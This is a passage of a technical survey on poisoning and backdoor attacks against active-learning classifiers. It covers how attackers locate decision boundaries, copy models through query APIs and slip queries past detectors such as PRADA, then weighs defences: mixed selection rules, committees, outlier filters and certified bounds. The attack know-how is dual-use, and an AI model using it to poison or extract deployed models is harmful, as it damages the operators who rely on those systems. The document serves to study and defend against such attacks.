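An attacker can deliberately place points near the boundary only if he can find it. The studies described so far make very different assumptions about what he knows. The table lists them roughly from most knowledge to least, and the row for Miller and colleagues follows the account in *Adversarial Learning*.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What he does not know |
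|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | The true distribution of inputs and classes, the selection rule, and the classifier after every round | Nothing that the attack needs |
| *Adversarial Learning* | The labelled set, the pool, and the classifier before every selection | The true distribution |
| Zhi and colleagues | The model's parameters just before the learner selects | The original training data |
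| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, grey-box | The confidence scores for any image he submits, and the selection rule | The architecture and parameters |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, black-box | The predicted label for any image he submits | The architecture, parameters and selection rule |
| Müller and Böttinger | The public feature extractor | The head and the selection rule |

Mendez's main experiments avoid the problem, because that attacker alters images after the learner has selected them.

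### What an outsider can find out

*Adversarial Learning* calls it wholly unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the true distribution. Anyone who knew it could write down the best possible classifier without training one, and even an insider can only estimate it from a finite data set. The paper also doubts that an attacker would know the classifier's parameters, unless the classifier is public in a setting where security doesn't matter or the attacker works for the company that designed the system.

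The paper's own attack doesn't require the attacker to know the data distribution, but it keeps most of the other assumptions. The attacker still sees the exact boundary before each label request, though an outsider could learn it only by probing. The digit experiment therefore addresses the objection about labelling mistakes but not the one about the attacker's access.

A linear classifier has one weight per feature and a constant, and each confidence score gives one equation in these unknowns. With 784 features, an attacker can solve for the boundary using 785 suitably chosen queries, if the service doesn't round its scores.

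An attacker who sees only the model's labels can find a point on the boundary by taking two images that the model classifies differently, querying the blend halfway between them, and repeating the process on the half in which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the original distance. Locating the whole boundary takes 784 such points, or nearly 8,000 queries. In the digit experiment, the attacker would have to repeat this after each new training label.

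Finding just one boundary point takes about ten queries, however many features there are. A large number of features is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to compare many possible points and choose the most harmful, but much less so for one who only wants the learner to select their point. However, a point found this way is a blend of two images and may have no clear correct label.

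### Copying a model through its answers

The usual reply to these objections is that a deployed model answers queries, so an attacker can train a copy of it, called a substitute, and study the copy as closely as he likes. He can even use active learning to do it:

1. Submit some examples to the target model and record its answers.
2. Train the substitute on them.
3. Pick further examples that the substitute is unsure about, or that differ most from the earlier ones.
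4. Submit those to the target, add its answers and retrain.

*Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2018) describes training a substitute model for a live service that classified text as subjective or objective and allowed 1,000 free calls a day. The researchers submitted tweets and received only labels. A substitute trained on 5,000 labels disagreed with the service on about 13% of test tweets, but collecting those labels and another 5,000 for testing would take ten days at the free rate.

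With 100 training tweets, the substitute disagreed with the service on 33 of 100 test tweets. Another 1,007 answers from the service reduced this to 19 when the tweets were chosen near the substitute's own boundary, but only to 31 when they were chosen at random. This version needed about 1,200 calls, which took two days. The test set was small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2018) similarly used active learning to reduce the number of queries needed for evasion attacks.

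In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) copied image and text classifiers without any data from the target's field. To copy the image classifiers, they submitted ordinary photographs from a shrunken version of ImageNet, even when the target classified handwritten digits or traffic signs. The table gives the share of the target's test images on which the copy and the target predicted the same label. It shows results for the best of five ways of choosing the photographs, except in the noise and 120,000-photograph columns.

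| Target model | 100,000 noise images, labels | 10,000 photographs, labels | 10,000 photographs, scores | 30,000 photographs, labels | 120,000 photographs, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 45.5% | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 93.7% |

In these experiments, 10,000 answers with confidence scores were about as useful for copying a model as 30,000 labels alone. Hiding the scores therefore slowed copying but didn't prevent it. The substitute models had the same architecture as their targets, which an outsider may not know.

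Choosing photographs carefully helped less than it did for Shi and colleagues. With 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the best selection method reached 78.4% agreement, compared with 76.8% for random selection. Using real photographs instead of noise made a far bigger difference.

Using real photographs as queries also helps the attacker avoid detection. *Adversarial Learning* points out that an earlier copying method, which could need ten thousand or more random queries, would be easy to detect because random inputs don't resemble any class. It argues that a service could spot them even if the attacker spread them over many accounts with ten queries each. Pal and colleagues report that their queries escaped the PRADA detector, which checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a normal distribution. A service could still notice that someone was sending photographs of animals to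 a traffic-sign classifier.

Both studies measure how often the two models give the same label, but an attacker on an active learner needs the two models to be unsure about the same inputs. Shi and colleagues later used their substitute for a poisoning attack, but that attack gives false labels to the examples classified most confidently. They reasoned that a changed label near the boundary might turn out to be correct. Their attack therefore doesn't test whether a substitute can find the target's uncertain region.

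### Points that only one model finds uncertain

Zhi and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between models. They raised the entropy of injected images on one model, then added the images to the pool of a learner with a different architecture or different random starting weights. Under the uncertainty-based rules, both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Standard techniques for improving transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, did not help. The paper describes this result in two sentences without figures, so readers cannot tell how close the rates it calls "comparable to Random" were to random selection, or how similar the models were.

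Their explanation is that models with similar performance can have different boundaries and so be uncertain about different images. The two bell-shaped clusters used earlier, centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, show how this can happen. Suppose one model's boundary leans 18 degrees to the left of vertical and another's leans 18 degrees to the right. Each model misclassifies 2.9% of examples, so they can disagree on at most 5.8%. A point on the first boundary, two units from where the boundaries cross, is 1.2 units from the second boundary. If the second model's confidence rises with distance about as fast as the true odds do, it gives the class it predicts for that point a probability of 99%.

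Moving an image to one model's boundary can make the mismatch worse. Suppose two linear models have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ of equal length, with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and both give an image log-odds of 4, a probability of 98%. The smallest change that moves the image to the first model's boundary is parallel to $w_1$ and lowers the second model's log-odds by only $4\cos\varphi$. If $\cos\varphi = 0.3$, the second model's log-odds are still 2.8, a probability of 94%, and a learner using that model would probably not select the image.

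Making the change 3.3 times as large would take the image to the second boundary too, but the attacker doesn't know the angle $\varphi$. If $\cos\varphi$ is really 0.6, the larger change takes the second model's log-odds to −4, which makes it 98% confident in the other class.

This may be why evasion attacks transfer between models more easily. Pal and colleagues found that evasion examples made on their substitute models fooled the target models more often than those made with an earlier copying method. An evading input only has to land on the wrong side of the boundary, so an attacker can allow for error by changing the input more. An injected point has to stay close to the boundary, and a larger change may move it past.

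The transfer test may somewhat understate how much a substitute model helps the attacker. In an ordinary pool, most images are easy for any competent model, and a substitute could at least help the attacker avoid those. If 90% of a pool were easy and the learner selected only from the rest, an attacker who knew only which images were hard would achieve ten times the random selection rate. The pool in the main experiments contained only images that the model misclassified. If the transfer test used the same kind of pool, it had already removed most of this advantage.

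### Why two attacks worked without the parameters

Double-Cross succeeded with black-box access and without a substitute model, so its success doesn't contradict the transfer result. The attacker's generator learned from the victim's answers, so any trigger it produced was already fitted to the victim's boundary. Double-Cross did not test whether a trigger made for one network would get images selected by another.

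The attacker may need as many as about 520,000 queries. At the text service's limit of 1,000 a day, that would take more than a year, and the operator would probably retrain the model in the meantime. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried stopping the generator's training early. The victim could still learn the resulting trigger, but the trigger was often easier to see. Whether a short run produced a faint trigger depended heavily on the generator's random starting point.

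Müller and Böttinger needed no queries, and the learner selected 94.8% of their injected examples on average. Their method gives the examples all-zero features, which many different heads will be uncertain about, so it doesn't aim at any particular boundary. But the attacker has to know exactly which feature extractor the learner uses. They tested only entropy selection, so the claim that the attacker doesn't need to know the selection rule rests on the argument that near-equal probabilities score well under all the usual rules.

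### The first round after injection

Even perfect knowledge of the boundary becomes outdated when the learner retrains. In the earlier threshold example, the first new label moves the boundary by 0.1, the second by 0.05, and so on. The boundary therefore moves fastest when the learner has few labels, which is also when clean data dilutes an injected point least.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the stripe trigger and 50 injected images, Zhi and colleagues found that selection rates under the uncertainty-based rules rose by only about 2.9 points on average between the first round and the tenth. For entropy without the search, the rise was about 0.6 points a round, or one extra image every three rounds. (The paper's round-by-round table has the labels for selection rate and attack success swapped.)

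Those gains are small partly because few images were left to select after the first round. The next table therefore shows the share of these remaining images that the learner selected in the following nine rounds, calculated from the paper's selection rates. Random selection should pick about 9% of them.

| Selection rule | No search | 5 search steps | 15 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
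| Entropy | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Margin | 10.5% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Least confidence | 6.2% | 4.2% | 0% |

Without the search, the leftover images did about as well as random ones. After the search they did worse, and the more steps the attacker had used, the worse they did.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the boundary moved after the first round, so images optimised for the old model were no longer uncertain for the new one. That would explain a fall to the random rate but not easily a fall below it. The backdoor may have caused the further drop. Once the model has trained on dozens of images that carry the trigger and the target label, it should confidently classify the remaining images, which also carry the trigger and belong to the target class. If so, the leftover images failed because the attack had already worked, and the attacker lost little. The experiment can't separate the two causes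 because every injected image carried the trigger.

Images that miss the first round are unlikely to be selected later, and Zhi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can't change his images after submitting them should get as many as possible selected at once. A stream-based learner discards whatever it doesn't select, so those images can't be selected later. An attacker who wants a high selection rate in every round has to make new images for each new version of the model. The full search needs about 75,000 predictions per round. Someone who holds the parameters can run them easily, but through a service that allowed 1,000 calls a day they would take about 75 days.

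## Defences that change which points are selected

Knowing the decision boundary doesn't help an attacker when the learner picks an example for some reason other than uncertainty, so the defence in *Adversarial Learning* adds a second selection rule. For each label request, the learner uses this rule with probability $p$ and uncertainty sampling otherwise. For the second rule, the paper proposes either random selection or a rule that estimates how much each label would help.

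### A limit on the attacker's share

Suppose that the other rule is random selection and that injected points make up a fraction $e$ of the pool. In the worst case, every example that the learner picks by uncertainty is an injected point. The attacker's expected share of the new labels is then at most

$$(1-p) + pe.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $e = 0.5\%$, this comes to 25.4%. The limit holds even if the attacker knows $p$ and the exact boundary.

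The protection requires more labels. The table gives the limit for several values of $p$, again with $e = 0.5\%$. The last column gives roughly how many labels the learner needs to find the threshold exactly in the earlier case of 1,000 examples along a line, when nobody attacks.

| $p$ | Largest expected share for the attacker | Labels needed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 75.1% | 13 |
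| 0.5 | 50.3% | 18 |
| 0.75 | 25.4% | 33 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 667 |

On real data uncertainty sampling saves less to begin with, so the cost of mixing should be smaller too.

The limit holds only on average, so a learner with few labels can exceed it by chance. At $p = 0.75$, there is about an 8% chance that at least five of the first ten picks will use uncertainty sampling. A learner that selects in batches can avoid this by fixing the split, for example at 25 uncertainty picks in every 100.

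The limit also assumes that the attacker can't influence the random draws and that $e$ stays small, but $e$ grows if the attacker keeps adding points. In the experiments in *Adversarial Learning*, the attacker adds one point per round to a pool of 190, so the first is about 0.5% of the pool. Points the learner doesn't select stay in the pool. If the learner mixed in random selection with $p = 0.75$, injected points would make up about 18% of the pool by the fiftieth label, and the limit would rise to 38%.

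Finally, the formula limits the attacker's share of the labels but not how many of the attacker's points are selected, and that number may matter more for a backdoor. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the learner requested 1,000 labels. If it had picked a quarter of those by entropy, those 250 selections could still have included all 50 injected images.

The mixture would at least have slowed the attack, since only about 25 of the poisoned images could have been selected in the first round. The other 25 might then have failed to be selected later, as the leftover images did in the actual experiment. The attack succeeded on 30.0% of test inputs when the learner selected about 18 poisoned images, and on 43.7% when it selected about 45. With 25 selected, the success rate would probably have been between 30% and 40%.

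Mixing should work better against the collisions that Müller and Böttinger created, where most of the harm seems to come from lost labels. Their injected images made up 12.6% of the STL-10 pool. With $p = 0.75$, these images would take up at most 34% of the 500 new labels. The one-layer head would then have had about 350 clean labels to train on instead of 20.

### Expected utility

The other candidate is to pick the example with the highest expected utility, $U(x_i)$. This score estimates how accurate the model would be after retraining with the example, averaged over the labels the example might receive. The attacker in *Adversarial Learning* uses the same score to find the least useful point on the boundary.

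The rule requires the learner to retrain once for each possible label of each candidate. With 190 examples and two classes, that means 380 retrainings per label request. A pool of 10,000 images in ten classes would need 100,000, which rules out the direct calculation for most neural networks.

### Results with and without the attack

*Adversarial Learning* compares the rules on the two bell-shaped clusters and on the handwritten 5s and 6s. The reported mixtures use expected utility as the other rule, so $p = 1$ means expected utility alone. The paper plots average test error after each query, and the table lists the main patterns.

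| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best rule on the digits | Worst rule on the digits, and a temporary rise in error on the clusters |
| Random selection | Poor on the digits | Resistant on both, but less accurate in the end than the mixtures on the clusters |
| Expected utility | Settles on a worse boundary | Error falls fastest at first, but the final boundary is still worse |
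| Mixtures, $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 | Little difference between values of $p$ | Accuracy improves as $p$ rises |

On the digits, the mixture with $p = 0.75$ reduced the error quickly and steadily despite the attack.

The paper concludes that mixing does not significantly reduce accuracy or slow learning when there is no attack. The similar results of the three mixtures are only indirect evidence for this, because an operator would want to compare them with pure uncertainty sampling. On the digits, pure uncertainty sampling performed best without the attack, so mixing did make performance somewhat worse there.

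The experiments are also small. On the clusters, all ten trials used the same 210 training examples and differed only in which ones started with labels. The trials therefore show how much the starting labels matter but not how much the results would vary with new data.

A more serious weakness is that the attack and the defence use exactly opposite criteria. The attacker injects the candidate with the lowest expected utility. Whenever the learner isn't using uncertainty sampling, it picks the example with the highest expected utility, so it will hardly ever choose an injected point that way. The paper acknowledges that this is why expected utility resisted the attack. The same opposition largely explains why the mixtures improved as $p$ rose. With $p = 0.75$, the attacker could expect only about a quarter of the labels.

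The result for random selection is more informative, because the attacker did not choose points that random selection would avoid. Random selection withstood the attack simply because the attacker's points were a small part of the pool.

### Why expected utility alone did worse

*Adversarial Learning* observes that expected utility picked many examples from one class, which biased the classifier after enough queries. It suggests estimating the class proportions and selecting examples to match them. Mixing in uncertainty sampling also reduced the imbalance.

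The way the score is calculated may be another reason. The true labels in the pool are unknown, so the score depends partly on whether the retrained model agrees with the current one. Suppose the current model gives an example a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being a 6. If retraining raises the probability of a 5 to 90%, the example contributes $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$ to the score. If retraining instead raises the probability of a 6 to 90%, the example contributes only 0.42, so the better model gets the lower score when the digit is actually a 6.

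The rule therefore tends to favour labels that increase the model's confidence in its current predictions. This works well when most of those predictions are right, but it may leave some early mistakes uncorrected.

### An attacker who knows the mixture

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that attackers who know about a defence have often defeated it by targeting it specifically. No experiment in *Adversarial Learning* includes an attacker who targets the defence, although the attacker already has everything he needs to calculate expected utility.

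The attacker could add two points in each round. One would lie on the boundary, and the other would have a higher expected utility than any clean example while teaching the learner as little as possible. Given the bias towards current predictions, he might look for the second among points whose labels would make the model more confident in its mistakes. If he could find one every time, his points could receive every label, whichever rule the learner used. It's not clear how often such points exist, particularly if the labeller always answers correctly.

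Random selection uses no score that the attacker could target. At $p = 0.75$, the attacker would have to add 5,000 examples to 10,000 clean ones, making up a third of the pool, to raise their share of the selected points from about a quarter to a half. Making each selected point more harmful might work better. The formula guarantees a limit on the attacker's share when random selection is mixed in, but the study reports no test of this defence. It does report tests of mixing in expected utility, which has no such guarantee.

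*Adversarial Learning* gives a reason to keep some uncertainty sampling, even though dropping it altogether would avoid the problem. Besides reducing the number of labels needed, uncertainty sampling is good at finding examples of classes that nobody has labelled yet, which matters in security work.

### Selecting for diversity

Some selection rules are designed to cover the whole pool instead of concentrating on the boundary. *Smart Cuts* (2025), a study of software vulnerability detection, describes one approach, which is to group similar examples into clusters and request labels for those at the cluster centres. Another approach, k-centre selection, repeatedly picks the example furthest from everything already selected.

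Selecting for diversity makes it harder for an attacker to get many similar points selected. It should work especially well against Müller and Böttinger's collisions, because all 500 injected images have nearly the same features. Once one of them is labelled, the others are so close to it that they fall to the bottom of a k-centre ranking. A clustering rule would probably put them all in one cluster and request one label. This defence works only if the learner measures distance with the feature extractor that the attacker targeted, and nobody appears to have tested it. The attacker could also respond by giving the images many different feature vectors.

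K-centre selection is also vulnerable because it favours outliers, the examples furthest from everything else. An attacker can submit an unusual example to get it selected, without having to find the decision boundary. However, outliers are easier to filter out before selection than points near the boundary.

A spread-out selection can waste many labels on examples that the model already classifies correctly. In the threshold example, ten evenly spaced labels would leave about 90 of the 1,000 examples undecided, compared with roughly 170 for random selection and none for uncertainty sampling.

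Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) ran the most relevant recent test in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, selecting training subsets from data that already had labels. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 by blending a faint picture into the images, trained a ResNet-18 on the full dataset, and compared rules for choosing a smaller set to retrain on. They report that aiming for full coverage, as k-centre selection does, makes poisoned images more likely to be included. Subsets chosen by entropy, margin or least confidence contained less than 5% poisoned images.

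Uncertainty sampling reduced the poison here because the model had already trained on the poisoned images and their labels. It had quickly learned the trigger and become confident about every image that carried it. An active learner has to score new images before it has their labels, so it lacks this confidence in the first round. In later rounds its situation becomes more like this model's, which may be why the leftover images in Zhi and colleagues' experiment did so badly.

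Even in Zhao and Wressnegger's own setting, the protection was unreliable when they measured uncertainty at a single point in training. The poisoned share of the subset varied widely, and the gap in uncertainty between clean and poisoned images shrank towards the end of training. Adding up each image's entropy over many passes through the data kept nearly all the poisoned images out of the subset. An active learner could keep a similar running total, but for unlabelled images it would again have to compute this before training on them.

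They also chose not to balance the selection across classes, because the poison was concentrated in the target class and balancing would have selected more of it. A quota for each class increases the number of target-class examples when the selection rule tends to avoid them and reduces it when the rule favours them. The class balancing that *Adversarial Learning* proposes could therefore still help against an attacker who makes target-class images uncertain, provided that the learner can tell which class they belong to before anyone labels them.

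Some selection rules combine uncertainty with a measure of how typical an example is. Mendez cites one such rule, DRE, which uses density and entropy to make adversarial examples less likely to be selected, and reports that it improves robustness by up to 24.40%. "Robustness" can refer to altered test inputs as well as to poisoned training data, so the figure alone doesn't show how well the rule resists injected points. Mendez's own experiments included no defences.

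### Committees of models

The learner can choose points using a committee, which is a group of models trained for the same task. It requests labels where the models disagree or where their average uncertainty is highest. This makes it harder for the attacker to find the boundary, because an example near one model's boundary may not be near the others'.

If an attacker raises an image's entropy to 2.2 nats on one of five models but it is only 0.2 on the other four, its average entropy is 0.6, so it ranks below a clean image with an entropy of 0.8 on all five. A rule based on disagreement between models would also skip the attacker's image if the other four models confidently predicted the same class.

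The best evidence for committees comes from a test by Zhi and colleagues, in which different random starting weights were enough to stop the attack from transferring between models. However, they were studying a weakness of the attack and didn't try a committee as a defence. An attacker who can see all the members doesn't need transfer, because he can optimise his images against their average.

An operator could keep the model that selects examples private. One model would answer public queries, and a second, trained from new random weights after the pool closes, would choose which examples to label. The attacker in Double-Cross would then be fitting his trigger to the wrong boundary. Training a second model takes more computing but should require few or no extra labels, because that model still selects examples by its own uncertainty.

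A committee defence would not work in every case. A linear support vector machine reaches the same boundary from any starting point, so its committee members would have to train on different subsets of the labels. Images with all-zero features would still be selected, because almost any head is uncertain about them.

### Choosing at random among several rules

Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several selection rules or switching between them at random, so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular one. They didn't test this, but their results show that the choice of rules matters. Switching among entropy, margin and least confidence would achieve nothing with two classes, because all three always select the same points.

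Choosing the selection method at random would help a little with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a learner that picked entropy, margin, least confidence or random selection with equal probability would have selected on average about 55% of the optimised images in the first round, compared with 89.4% for entropy alone. Entropy and least confidence are too similar for each to add separate protection.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a broader mixture, in which the learner chooses among uncertainty, outliers, random selection and examples likely to belong to a category of interest. These rules differ more from one another, and each serves a purpose for the operator, so fewer labels are wasted. But an attacker can satisfy more than one of them. If the learner is equally likely to use each of the four rules, injecting boundary points gives the attacker about a quarter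 of the labels, and adding outliers could give him half. If he can also imitate the category the operator is looking for, his share could reach three quarters.

*Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) evaluates ways of combining selection rules for accuracy and energy use. This could help an operator estimate how a combination would affect both, but not how well it would resist an attacker.

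How often the learner switches rules also matters. If it randomly picks one of the four rules in Zhi and colleagues' experiment for each whole round, the chance of going ten rounds without picking entropy or least confidence is only about one in 1,000. Injected images stay in the pool until one of those two rules is picked. By then the learner may no longer be uncertain about them, so the delay could protect it more than the random choice itself.

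## Filtering suspicious points and training against them

A learner can also keep uncertainty sampling and try to remove the injected points. The operator can filter the pool before selection, the labeller can refuse to label odd examples, or the operator can filter the labelled set before retraining.

Filtering the pool before labelling avoids wasting labels on suspicious points, but the filter can use only the inputs. A filter applied after labelling can also compare each example with others of the same class, though by then a poisoned example has already used up a label. Refusing to label an example also wastes a request, but it keeps the example out of the training set.

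### Removing outliers

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* tests filters that need a small set of trusted, labelled examples. In one version, the operator measures the distance from each trusted example to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class, then sets a threshold for each class that is above, for instance, 99% of these distances. The filter then removes any new example whose distance exceeds the threshold for its labelled class.

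Outlier filtering worked well against attacks that choose the most damaging points. On a collection of emails, adding 20% poisoned examples raised a spam filter's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the outlier filter brought it back to 11.4%. In a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, poisoning raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a filter that kept 90% of the trusted examples reduced it to 7.9%.

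The filter succeeded because the attack had pushed its points far from the clean data. The classifier's squared error on a point is $(f(x)-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 or −1, and it grows without limit as the point moves deeper into the wrong class's region. On the boundary $f(x)=0$, so the squared error is 1 whichever label the point receives. An attacker who wants the learner to select his points therefore has no reason to move them far from the boundary. In the paper, flipped labels were much harder to detect, presumably because the inputs are genuine.

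The need for a trusted set is another obstacle. The email experiment used 200 trusted examples, as many as the classifier trained on. An active learner that begins with 20 labels doesn't have a trusted set of that size.

### The cost of filtering at the boundary

The two bell-shaped clusters from earlier show what it costs to remove a point on the boundary. They are centred at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1, so an injected point at $(0,0)$ lies 2 units from each centre. Suppose a filter removes every labelled example that is at least $r$ units from the centre of its own class. The share of each class that it removes is

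$$e^{-r^2/2}.$$

At $r=2$, the filter removes the injected point and 13.5% of each class. A larger radius removes fewer clean examples but lets the attacker use part of the boundary.

| Radius | Clean examples removed | Where the attacker can still place a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32.5% | No closer than 0.5 units to the boundary |
| 2 | 13.5% | Just beside the boundary, level with the centres |
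| 2.5 | 4.4% | On the boundary, up to 1.5 units above or below $(0,0)$ |
| 3 | 1.1% | On the boundary, up to 2.2 units above or below $(0,0)$ |

The easiest points to remove are often the least harmful. In the earlier support vector machine example, a correctly labelled point at $(0,6)$ raised the error only slightly, to 2.9%, and almost any radius would exclude it. The point at $(0,0)$ raised the error to 8.0% and is the hardest boundary point to exclude.

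Knowing a point's label doesn't help a filter catch poison on the boundary, because a boundary point is equally far from both class centres. The label helps a great deal when a point elsewhere is falsely labelled. For example, a point at $(3,0)$ labelled as belonging to the left-hand class lies 5 units from that class's centre. A filter that removes points this far out also removes about four clean examples in a million.

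If applied before labelling, the filter would have to keep any example close enough to either centre. With a radius of 2, it would remove about 12% of all clean examples but roughly two-thirds of those within 0.1 units of the boundary. Those are the examples that uncertainty sampling would pick first.

Distance from the centre is less useful for detecting poisoned points when the data has more features. Suppose the clusters had 784 independent features and their centres were still 4 units apart. The squared distance of a clean example from its centre would average 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. If an attacker moved copies of real examples straight onto the boundary, as in *Adversarial Learning*, their squared distance would average 787. A filter that removed the most distant 5% of clean examples would remove only about 6% of the copies.

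### Certified bounds

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack can do to a learner that removes outliers and trains on the rest. They assume the attacker knows the filter and all the clean training data, and can add points with any labels but can't change existing points.

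They study two filters. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of the class on an example's label and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centre of the other class, the filters keep examples that satisfy

$$\text{Sphere:}\quad \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y \qquad\qquad \text{Slab:}\quad |\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y.$$

The sphere filter measures distance from the centre in every direction, while the slab filter measures it only along the line joining the centres. In the two-cluster example, a slab filter could remove the point at $(0,0)$ while discarding only 4.6% of each class. But the attacker could move the point 0.05 units to the right, where the true odds are still only 55 to 45, and with a correct label it would pass the filter.

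To calculate the limit, suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ points from the set $F$ that the filter lets through. For any model $\theta$, the combined training loss is at most

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Here $L(\theta;D_c)$ is the total loss on the clean data and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The worst attack on a fixed model puts every poisoned point where the loss is highest. The algorithm finds the point with the highest loss, adjusts the model to reduce $U$, and repeats. The lowest $U$ it finds is an upper bound on the damage. The points it found also form a real attack, so comparing their effect with the bound shows how close the bound is to the worst case.

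The bound assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the test loss, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that strongly affect the model.

Steinhardt and colleagues tried attacks on two image tasks, and none raised the error above 4% with 30% poisoned data added when the filter used the true class centres. The certified limits were 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for pictures of dogs and fish. On film reviews, however, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the large number of features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker more ways around the filter.

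Real operators don't know the true centres. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, an attacker with 30% could shift the estimates and raise the error on the digits to 40%. An active learner would have the same problem, probably more severely, because the attacker can supply a large share of its few labels.

Both assumptions are doubtful in active learning. There are few clean labeled examples, and the learner chose them because they were unusual, so they don't represent the test data well. As the clusters showed, a filter strict enough to exclude boundary points also removes many of the clean examples that are most useful for training.

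The value of $\epsilon$ can also be far higher. In Müller and Böttinger's experiments, a learner with 20 clean labels sometimes selected all 500 injected examples, which makes $\epsilon$ equal to 25. For a support vector machine, a point on the boundary has a loss of 1. If the filter lets such points through, the bound reaches 1 once there are as many of them as clean examples, which allows an error rate of 100%. The bounds also cover only ordinary test inputs, so they don't limit how well a backdoor works.

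### Limiting influence inside a band

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, prove that outlier removal can work close to the boundary under certain conditions. Their attacker supplies a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, chooses both the inputs and the labels, and can respond to everything the learner does. The learner looks for a linear boundary through the origin. In each round, it takes four steps:

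1. Keep only the unlabelled examples in a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give every example in the band a weight between 0 and 1, with low weights for those that could have too much influence.
3. Pick examples at random according to these weights and request their labels.
4. Fit a new boundary to the labels, keeping it close to the old one, and make the band narrower.

The filtering therefore takes place before labelling. If the band contains $m$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the weights must satisfy

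$$q_1(w\cdot x_1)^2+\dots+q_m(w\cdot x_m)^2\le m\sigma^2$$

for every candidate boundary $w$ close to the current one, where $\sigma^2$ is a limit fixed for that round. The average weight must also stay close to 1, so the learner can't simply discard most of the data.

This condition catches points that lie far out along the boundary, where a single point could otherwise outweigh many clean examples. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution, the band extends 0.1 units on each side, and a candidate boundary is tilted by 0.1 radians. For clean examples in the band, $(w\cdot x)^2$ averages about 0.013. For a point on the current boundary 20 units out in the direction of the tilt, it is about 4, roughly 300 times as large. The learner must therefore give such points very little total weight.

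An injected point among clean examples can keep its full weight, but its influence is then similar to theirs. The method limits the combined harm from injected points without needing to identify them.

The attacker's share still grows as the band narrows. If injected points make up 0.5% of the pool and all lie in a band that contains 5% of the clean examples, they make up about 9% of the band, or about a third if the band contains only 1% of the clean examples. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the learner can still reach any sufficiently small target error $\epsilon$ with high probability, provided that $\eta$ is below a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. (Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, not the attacker's share as in the previous bound.) No learner can guarantee this if $\eta$ exceeds $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, so the result is within a constant factor of the best possible. The number of labels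 grows only with a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which preserves the main benefit of active learning.

The proof requires the inputs to follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. The density must have the form $e^{-\psi(x)}$ for a convex function $\psi$, the mean must be zero, and the features must be uncorrelated with a variance of 1. A standard normal distribution qualifies, but the two clusters together don't, even after rescaling, because their density dips at the boundary and a log-concave density can't have two separate peaks. The dip leaves fewer clean examples in the band to outweigh the injected ones.

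The guarantee also applies only to the overall error of a linear classifier, so it doesn't cover backdoors or neural networks. But its central idea, limiting how much the selected points can collectively move the boundary, suits active learning better than removing every unusual point.

Awasthi and colleagues also describe an older filter, by Kalai and others, that removes pairs of examples that are too close together. Such pairs are rare when the clean data are evenly spread over many dimensions, so a cluster of them suggests that someone is coordinating the points. Such a filter might catch Müller and Böttinger's collisions if it compared features instead of pixels.

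### Refusals and label checks

*Adversarial Learning* argues for human refusal as part of a wider case that classifiers shouldn't have to assign every input to a known class. An "unknown" option would be useful against the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, because a message containing a whole dictionary is odd even for spam, and the operator could leave it out of the spam training examples.

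Refusing to label examples near the boundary withholds the labels that uncertainty sampling requests first, even if it rejects little of the clean data. In the two-cluster example, the odds are less than about 7 to 1 within 0.5 units of the boundary, and refusing every example in that strip would reject only 6% of the clean data. The learner also has to remove a refused example from the pool, or it may request the same label again.

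The workers in the Double-Cross experiment could answer "unsure" but did so for only four of the 210 triggered images. That option therefore seems more useful against blends of two digits than against recognisable pictures with faint noise.

False labels need a different check because, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes, flipping labels leaves no strange-looking traces in the data itself. Neural networks don't solve the problem on their own, since they can fit incorrect labels as well as correct ones, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

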